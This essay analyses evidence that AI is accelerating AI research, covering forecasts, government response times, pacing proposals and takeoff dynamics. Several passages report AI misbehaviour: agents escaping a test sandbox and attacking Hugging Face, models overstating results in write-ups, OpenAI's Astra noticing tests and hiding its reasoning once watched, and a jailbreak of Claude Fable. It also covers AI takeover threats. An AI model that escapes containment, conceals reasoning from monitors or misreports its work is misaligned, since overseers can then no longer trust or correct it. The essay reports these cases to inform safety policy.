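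METR contradicted Anthropic on one important point, though. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was still below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic is now past the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's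 stock market filing said only that the company might reach it imminently.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the index shows. In informal emoji polls on Slack, users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

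METR rightly treats these polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". People also find it hard to estimate how long their work would have taken without tools they now use all day.

Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, development could be only about twice as fast, because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. If staff work takes up half the time needed to develop a model, and the training runs and experiments that fill the rest can't be sped up, making staff 12 times as fast would make the whole process 1.85 times as fast. Even infinitely fast staff would only double its speed. This split is hypothetical, but a company with it would already have gained most of the speed-up that AI could bring by helping staff.

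Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems, and that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that if engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of that work, instant coding could at most have doubled their output of code. An eightfold rise means that the other work also got faster, or that much of the new code needed less thought. Some of it probably did need less thought; in April, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors that engineers would otherwise have left alone.

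### How much of the research AI does

According to AI company figures, the share of research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% in about November 2027. That date may be too early, because the last tasks people hand over will probably be the hardest.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, points out that in a graph Anthropic published, AI completed no research and development tasks entirely on its own, though it collaborated on or led more than 90% of them. In METR's interviews, researchers similarly said that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though they described "signs of life".

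Naam finds OpenAI's figures even more sobering. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. An eight-hour day contains 32 quarter-hour tasks, and a system that had an 86% chance of success on each and never repaired a mistake would complete all 32 less than 1% of the time. Real agents do notice some of their errors, but people stay involved in long tasks because even a modest failure rate on short steps adds up.

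Going by benchmarks, Naam estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, should complete four-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. Inside OpenAI, however, models reached 80% only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but the gap is wide enough to make benchmark trends a doubtful guide to automated research. July's results inside OpenAI were also no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. The models may not have been getting more reliable at this work, or staff may have given them harder tasks as they improved, which would hide the progress.

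### Problems with and without a score

The strongest results come from problems with a goal fixed in advance. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Scores were set so that 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% matched that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to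 full-sized models.

Two tests by outside researchers required something closer to original research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

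In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering. The human researchers then judged the results and rejected both.

Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and the models tested are no longer the best available. Still, in both tests the agents could build and run things, but what they produced was not good enough as research, and at least in Epoch's test they failed to recognise this. Anthropic has found some improvement in judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows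 that models are improving, but not that their judgement is better than researchers', because the researcher had gone wrong in every case.

All of this is consistent with METR's result, because a company can double its pace by having AI do the engineering while people choose the ideas. Whether the pace can keep rising depends more on the part of the work that Epoch and Kirgis tested.

### A speed-up that grows and one that does not

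A doubled pace could come from a feedback loop that is still getting stronger or from one that has already produced most of the speedup it can. Yudkowsky's k helps to show why. Suppose people and their growing budgets contribute one unit of progress in each generation of AI, and each unit made in one generation adds k units to the next. Gains from older generations stop adding speed because ideas have become harder to find. The table shows the pace relative to a world without AI help. Its top row describes a company that gets one excellent new tool, which doubles the pace once and never improves.

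| | Start | 1 generation | 2 | 3 | 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new tool | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 or less |
| k = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 |
| k = 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 10 |
| k = 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 | no limit |

Every row contains a figure close to METR's 1.9. If k is 0.5, feedback does speed up progress, but the pace levels off at double, whereas if k is 1.1, the pace passes 1.9 early and keeps rising. METR's estimate is also an average over a year, so it isn't enough on its own to tell whether the pace was still rising at the end of that year.

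### Naam's estimate against METR's

In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but thinks that each round would face diminishing returns and that a runaway loop would therefore need a major conceptual breakthrough.

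If a loop sustains itself when k is 1, Naam's estimate puts k at 0.1 to 0.2 today. In the simple model above, the pace eventually settles at 1/(1 − k), which is between 1.11 and 1.25 for those values. METR's figures imply that AI has already raised the pace to about 1.7. The formula gives that pace when k is 1 − 1/1.7, or about 0.41, and k must be higher if the pace has not settled yet. The loop would then need to become at most 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself, rather than the 5 to 10 times implied by Naam's estimate.

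| METR's figure for the whole speed-up | Part due to AI (80% of the increase) | Lowest k that fits | How much stronger the loop must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

Naam's estimate is therefore consistent only with values near the bottom of METR's range. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Naam already expects AI to become superhuman wherever a machine can check the answers. If messy research has sped up much less, the loop as a whole may be closer to Naam's figure. The model is also crude, since it treats all progress as one quantity and k as a constant. But if the pace has really doubled, mostly because of AI, the loop is probably stronger than Naam described.

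### What to measure next

Repeating METR's measurement would help most, but one repeat would not be enough. One generation after a reading of 1.9, the pace would be about 1.9 if k were 0.5 and about 2.7 if k were 0.9, and both values lie inside METR's interval. After three or four generations, the two would be far enough apart to distinguish. The next major model will provide one such reading, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic has delayed the start of that model's pretraining from November to January.

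Telling 0.9 from 1.1 would take longer, but the difference would matter less to people living through those first few generations, because the pace rises severalfold either way.

A rising pace would be evidence about the loop only if analysts also knew how fast staff and compute were growing. The cleanest check would be a version of the randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose, in which some teams lose access to the newest AI for a few weeks. This would replace METR's subjective 80% figure with a measurement, at least for work that shows results within weeks.

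Better measures would also help. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models has improved over time and has asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It does not depend on a choice of benchmark tasks, but it covers only the first stage of training and also improves when a company simply uses more compute.

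The measured speed also depends on how analysts fit the trend. When Epoch AI examined whether capabilities had accelerated, it fitted eight growth curves, the simplest a straight line, to four versions of each dataset. One version filled in the days between record-setting models, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise seem to be progressing faster. This concern is relevant to Anthropic, which had three new internal models in about four months. Analysts could also use those models to measure the generation time, as Ord suggests, if the company disclosed how much of the work on each model its predecessor had done.

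### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, revised its predictions in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update forecasts two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which exists when a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

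All the forecasters in the group now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of the Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs in which AI has sped up progress 1.7 times by now | February 2027 |
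| Recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The growing boost to research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity, continued exponentially | mid-2028 |

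The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods use figures from Anthropic, METR's estimate or both, so an error in those would move several dates at once. The February date becomes later when the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

The group's forecasts have moved a long way in a short time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 for a much easier milestone, an AI that a company would not give up even to keep all its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, then gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

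Even the most aggressive settings in that August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong and are looking for the reason. But because the result seemed so unlikely beforehand, there is also some reason to suspect the measurement, especially since nobody outside Anthropic and METR can see most of the evidence.

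Cotra reaches a similar date with a simple extrapolation, which leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The measurements have not settled whether it does, as the table of k values shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of something like a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if none existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

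Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking in a personal capacity, made the most alarming prediction of the month. He saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone or something would overthrow the government. Mowshowitz summarises this view as a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. Christiano was warning of a risk, while the AI Futures Project forecast a median date for a capability, so the two can't be averaged. Mother Jones describes the prediction of an overthrow by May as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

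## Whether people and governments could react in time

A government that began work on an AI law today and took two years to pass it would finish after most of the dates in those forecasts. How much that matters depends on how much AI advances in the meantime.

Response time includes noticing a problem, deciding what to do and acting, and these stages can differ greatly in length. A company may decide in an afternoon to guard its models better and then need months to do it, while a hundred governments may watch a problem for years without agreeing on a remedy. The table shows how much AI progress happens during the whole response, measured by how long the same progress would have taken before AI began to speed up research.

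| Response time | Progress at 2 times the old rate | At 10 times | At 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months | 4 years 2 months |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 100 years |

METR estimates that Anthropic is already progressing at about twice the old rate. At that pace, a response that takes two years would arrive after four years' worth of progress at the old rate, slightly more than the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. At ten times the old rate, it would arrive after 20 years' worth.

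The largest figures assume that the pace holds for the whole period, which it probably wouldn't. Davidson and Houlden's ranges imply that software has room for 6 to 16 years of progress at the old rate before it reaches its ceiling. At 50 times that rate, a software explosion would reach it in less than four months, so a response that took two years would come long after the explosion had ended.

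### How long responses have taken

It can take months for people and governments to learn of an AI incident. In September 2026, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google may have known earlier, but governments could not respond until they heard about it. Detection was faster when a victim was watching for intrusions. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced in July that its own models were responsible.

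Deciding can take far longer. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts now have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Even if AI progress only doubled in speed, those 15 years of talks and drafting would bring as much progress as 30 years at the old rate.

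Governments can also act within hours. On Friday 12 June 2026, the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, and the officials thought Anthropic did not take it seriously enough. By Monday, Anthropic's staff were in Washington to negotiate. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that both models were back on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order.

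The difference lies mostly in who had to agree. One government could use export-control powers that already existed, and one company had to comply. In Geneva, the United States wanted a nonbinding agreement reached over five years, and Russia resisted any binding rules.

The June order may also have been too hasty. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix some code, and Mowshowitz says that older models easily found the same weaknesses, so the danger may not have been new. The government did not set up a procedure for future cases. An outgoing White House adviser said that President Trump would never create a formal licensing regime for AI, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #176 Part 2*, takes to mean more case-by-case decisions. Such decisions can work against a finished model, but research inside several companies is harder to stop by emergency order because officials would first have to know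 what to forbid.

### What a slow takeoff would offer

Many people who are less worried about response times expect a slow takeoff. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines this as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and similarly over eight years before it first doubles within two.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, whereas world output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Before the economy began doubling every year, people would therefore live through much faster growth than they had ever known. This is still quick by some standards. AI Impacts, a research group, lists the definition beside Bostrom's bands, which would class a takeoff of a few years as moderate.

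Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. The earlier AI would already transform the world, with economic and military effects almost as large as those of the later one. Christiano guessed that AI capable of producing 50% annual growth would arrive years before AI capable of 100%. A slow takeoff in his sense therefore brings large effects sooner, because weaker systems produce them first.

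If Christiano is right, people will get warnings, because wide deployment would show millions of users what the systems can do, and the failures of weak systems would teach people about stronger ones. The Hugging Face break-in is a fair example. About 1,200 AI agents escaped from their isolated test environment and hundreds of them attacked the platform, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to agreements on slowing down. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra. Altman said companies might have to pace AI development so society has time "to harden", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

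The incident also helped to persuade Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that the incident did little economic damage but that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He thinks that slowing down in 2023, when some people first called for it, would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can learn more by studying them.

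A weaker system failed, few people got hurt, and companies changed course, roughly as the slow-takeoff argument would lead us to expect, but this took time. Amodei published that essay in September, two months after the break-in, and an outline of possible legislation at the end of November. At Anthropic's doubled pace, those four months contained about eight months of progress at the old rate. At ten times the old rate, they would have contained more than three years.

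### Why slowness may not be enough

AI progress could be continuous and still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The post discusses an earlier model by Tom Davidson, in which AI took about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI followed within another year. That forecast has no sudden jump, but the whole transition takes less than a third as long as the talks in Geneva.

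People who rely on economic growth as a warning could also get it too late. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. World output then grows by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and more than 400% in the fourth, even though the AI part's growth rate never changes. Someone who watched only total output would see one good year and one remarkable year, and then have almost no time left to react.

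An AI could escape human control or help someone seize power before economic growth speeds up, while most factories and offices still look ordinary. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. World output had not come close to doubling in four years. Christiano's old prediction that output would double in four years before it doubled in one could still prove right, but the four-year doubling would have come too late to serve as a warning.

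#### Research that outsiders cannot see

Wide deployment helps people notice changes only if companies release their best models, and companies use those models internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that humans may have little or no oversight of automated research. A company that relies on AI systems to do its research also employs fewer people who could notice a problem and tell others.

Outside checks are still weak. Six METR staff have what Anthropic calls "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones points out that such access depends on company policy and gives them far less independence than bank examiners have. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

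#### Rivals

A company that notices a danger may still hesitate to act on it. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its competitors can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks, but in 2025 it had changed its safety rules to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

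Companies could gain time by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky because a court could treat the deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight says that existing exemptions give only partial protection and that companies may need help from the government or new legislation. Legal review and lawmaking would then delay the agreement.

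Foreign competition may be a weaker reason to hurry than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Slower American progress would leave them less to follow. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' ninefold advantage in compute also gives it room to slow down. Neither argument applies to a company whose closest competitor is also American. Whether a rival could use a short lead to dominate is a separate question.

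Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it would delay its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was also joining stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

#### Safety work that lags behind

AI may speed up capability research more than safety research. Suppose it makes capability research ten times faster and safety research four times faster. After one year, companies have ten years' worth of capability progress and four years' worth of safety progress. Spreading the same progress over two years would leave the ratio unchanged but double the time available for everything that runs at human speed, such as legislation.

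Testing may even get slower. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning after learning that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, expects better models to have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in large groups of agents or over long tasks.

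If new models also arrive more often, testers fall behind. When a new model arrives every six months and tests take one month, testers are nearly always studying the latest one. If a new model arrives every month and tests take three, three newer models have come out by the time testers finish with one.

Public debate is slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He says that in four years, the length of one American presidential term, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

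### Using AI to respond faster

AI could also help people and governments respond faster. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. An AI monitor can read far more activity logs than a human team, and AI can write software patches, draft laws and summarise thousands of comments on a proposal. Chan and colleagues want citizens, civil society and every branch of government to have the means to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

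How much time AI saves a government depends on which parts of the response it speeds up. Suppose a government takes 4 weeks to notice a problem, 12 to decide what to do and 8 to act, or 24 weeks in all. If AI cuts noticing to 1 week and acting to 2, but deciding still takes 12, the total falls to 15 weeks. Even if noticing and acting took no time, the response would still take 12 weeks. Thorstad raised the same limit as an objection to predictions of fast AI research.

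Decisions are hard to speed up because much of the work is choosing between competing goals. An AI can estimate how many jobs a rule would eliminate and how much it would reduce the risk of an attack, but people have to weigh one against the other, and those who lose out have to accept the decision or at least comply with it. People also need to know whether to trust the AI's analysis. For example, a government worried that the newest models deceive their testers can't settle the question by asking one of those models.

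Officials could let AI make the decision as well, which would remove the delay, but then people would no longer be the ones reacting. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* uses "handoverism" for plans to let AI take charge, and discusses an alternative from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Barak wants humans to stay in control by using trustworthy AIs to monitor other AIs and stay ahead of them. Even this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

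AI help is therefore most convincing where people have agreed on the goal beforehand and can check the result, as with patching known software flaws. Even there it has a limit, since Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could fix them. An agreed procedure can also save time. Wang's version of a rule against deploying untested models would let an auditor release one early in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

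### Slowing down to gain time

People can slow AI development instead of trying to respond to it faster. This is usually called pacing, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. WPXI quotes him calling six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

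The AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep testing ideas during the six weeks, so a training run that starts in January can use better methods than one in November could have used. The new model arrives later but is better, which makes up for most of the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

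The delay may still be worthwhile, because six weeks of extra security work can protect the new model against theft from its first day. But powerful AI would arrive only three days later, which gives governments almost no extra time to react.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law set such limits for all frontier companies, and suggests 60 to 90 days at first.

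A waiting period applies to every new model, so it has a larger effect than delaying a single training run. The table gives the AI Futures Project's estimates. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep complying throughout the takeoff.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
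| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |
| Cap of 15% on compute for capability research, from January 2027 | about a year for the intelligence explosion |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. During a wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their result is not an independent check on the earlier estimates, because an error in the model would affect both sets.

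The compute cap achieves the most because it slows the research itself. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable. Under a cap, it would shift most of that to serving customers and to safety research, so safety work could speed up while capability work slowed. Larsen and Dean still think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable policy.

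People disagree widely about how much time is enough. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock's figures suggest that the waiting periods would add less than that. Lifland thinks many years are needed, and therefore an agreement with China. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

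Outsiders also have to take the slowdown on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can see when pretraining begins. The company also decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify, and that companies must use the extra time to put serious controls in place.

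### What to prepare beforehand

Chan and colleagues offer the broadest list of measures for an intelligence explosion. Some shorten response time and others lengthen the takeoff.

| Proposal | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Auditors inside AI companies, and required reports on automation and the pace of progress | Shortens response time: officials notice sooner |
| International sharing of information about incidents | Shortens response time: other countries notice sooner |
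| Emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, job losses and loss of control | Shortens response time: less to decide in the crisis |
| The means to shut down high-stakes AI experiments | Shortens response time: officials can act at once. Lengthens the takeoff if they use it |
| A speed limit on the growth of capabilities | Lengthens the takeoff |
| Safety requirements that companies must meet before they continue | Lengthens the takeoff if safety work falls behind |
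| Tools for verifying international agreements | Shortens response time: countries can reach a deal sooner. Makes a joint slowdown possible |

The two kinds of measure depend on each other. Officials would get little use from a shutdown option if they learned about a dangerous experiment four months later, or from a speed limit if nobody could measure speed. Chan and colleagues therefore ask for reports on how much research AI does, how companies divide their research spending and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.

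Compute may be the easiest of these to check. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their chips and that independent auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs these audited reports, even a waiting period that does not mention compute, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips.

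People disagree about how much a government must prepare in advance to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could already require its companies to slow down, and could set this up quickly. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the kind of slowdown they prefer will be impossible without preparation now. The June export-control order suggests that a crude stop needs little preparation. A government would need much more to slow only the riskiest research and keep companies from evading the rule.

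Fist and colleagues are also unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, since a government may do it badly. But they favour building up transparency, government expertise and verification tools, because little would be lost if the explosion never came. This is a strong argument for starting with the measures that shorten response time, but a weaker one for a speed limit, which delays the benefits of AI whether or not the danger is real.

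The strongest reason to start early is that the measures take time to set up. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, quotes Chan and colleagues' warning that "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. If progress reached ten times the old rate, a government that took two years to respond would face what would have been 20 years of progress at the old rate. Preparing well enough to respond in six months would cut that to five years, and also limiting progress to twice the old rate would cut it to one.

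## Whether a leader could take control before rivals begin

If one developer's takeoff lasts three weeks and its closest rival is three months behind, the leader's takeoff will end before the rival's begins. For the rest of those three months, the leader would be the only one with AI far beyond the human level. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a leader in this position would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, and might use it to form a singleton. He expected several projects to take off at the same time only if takeoff were slow compared with the usual lag between them.

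A project with a decisive lead could form a singleton by using its technology to stop everyone else from catching up. A singleton need not be a dictatorship. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, includes a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that hardly anyone notices in daily life.

To take control before rivals begin, a leader needs a lead that lasts and is large enough to overpower everyone else, and it must be able and willing to use that lead. A short takeoff helps make the lead larger but doesn't guarantee the other conditions.

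### What a lag is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with capability doubling every D months, and one is L months behind the other. The leader is then ahead by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

A leader six months ahead of a rival is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every 12 months, 4 times if it doubles every 3 months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. The same lead can therefore be a minor commercial advantage or an enormous gap in capability.

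Under steady doubling, this factor never changes. At time t the leader has reached 2^(t/D) and the follower 2^((t−L)/D), so their ratio is 2^(L/D), which doesn't depend on t. With monthly doublings, the leader might be at 64 when the follower is at 1. A month later they are at 128 and 2. The difference has doubled, but the ratio is still 64.

The ratio does change if growth speeds up or slows down. The table reuses the two loops from the earlier comparison of a slow explosion and a fast fizzle, and adds to each a follower that starts six months after the leader.

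| Years since the leader started | Steady doubling every year | Accelerating loop (p = 1.2) | Slowing loop (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the follower starts) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 21 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 420 | 1.4 |

In the accelerating loop, the leader gains little for several years and then pulls far ahead in the last year. In the slowing loop, the leader is 21 times ahead on the day the follower starts and loses most of that lead within a few years. A leader whose progress was about to slow would therefore have its largest advantage at the beginning and a reason to use it quickly.

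A ceiling on progress has a similar effect. If both developers reach the same limit, the follower gets there L months after the leader, and the lead disappears unless the leader has already used it. Even in three months, an AI thinking at the speeds Forethought suggests could do decades of planning for taking over the world.

More chips can also offset a lag. If the leader's software is four times as efficient but a rival has four times as many chips, the two can do the same amount of AI work. The leader may still have the smarter system, which the formula does not account for.

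### How far behind rivals are now

The gap between the leading American developers is too small to say with confidence who is ahead. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported on 28 October 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 59. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it about two weeks later with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

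Even that order depends on the settings and the test. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting and ties with its rivals at 62 one setting lower. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of AI rankings, reported that Google held the top three places on Arena in the last week of November and Fable 5.2 came eighth. Arena ranks models by people's votes for the better of two anonymous answers. It measures what people like rather than how well a model could do research, so it is a poor guide to who would take off first.

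Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, so the lag has stayed within a few months without a clear trend.

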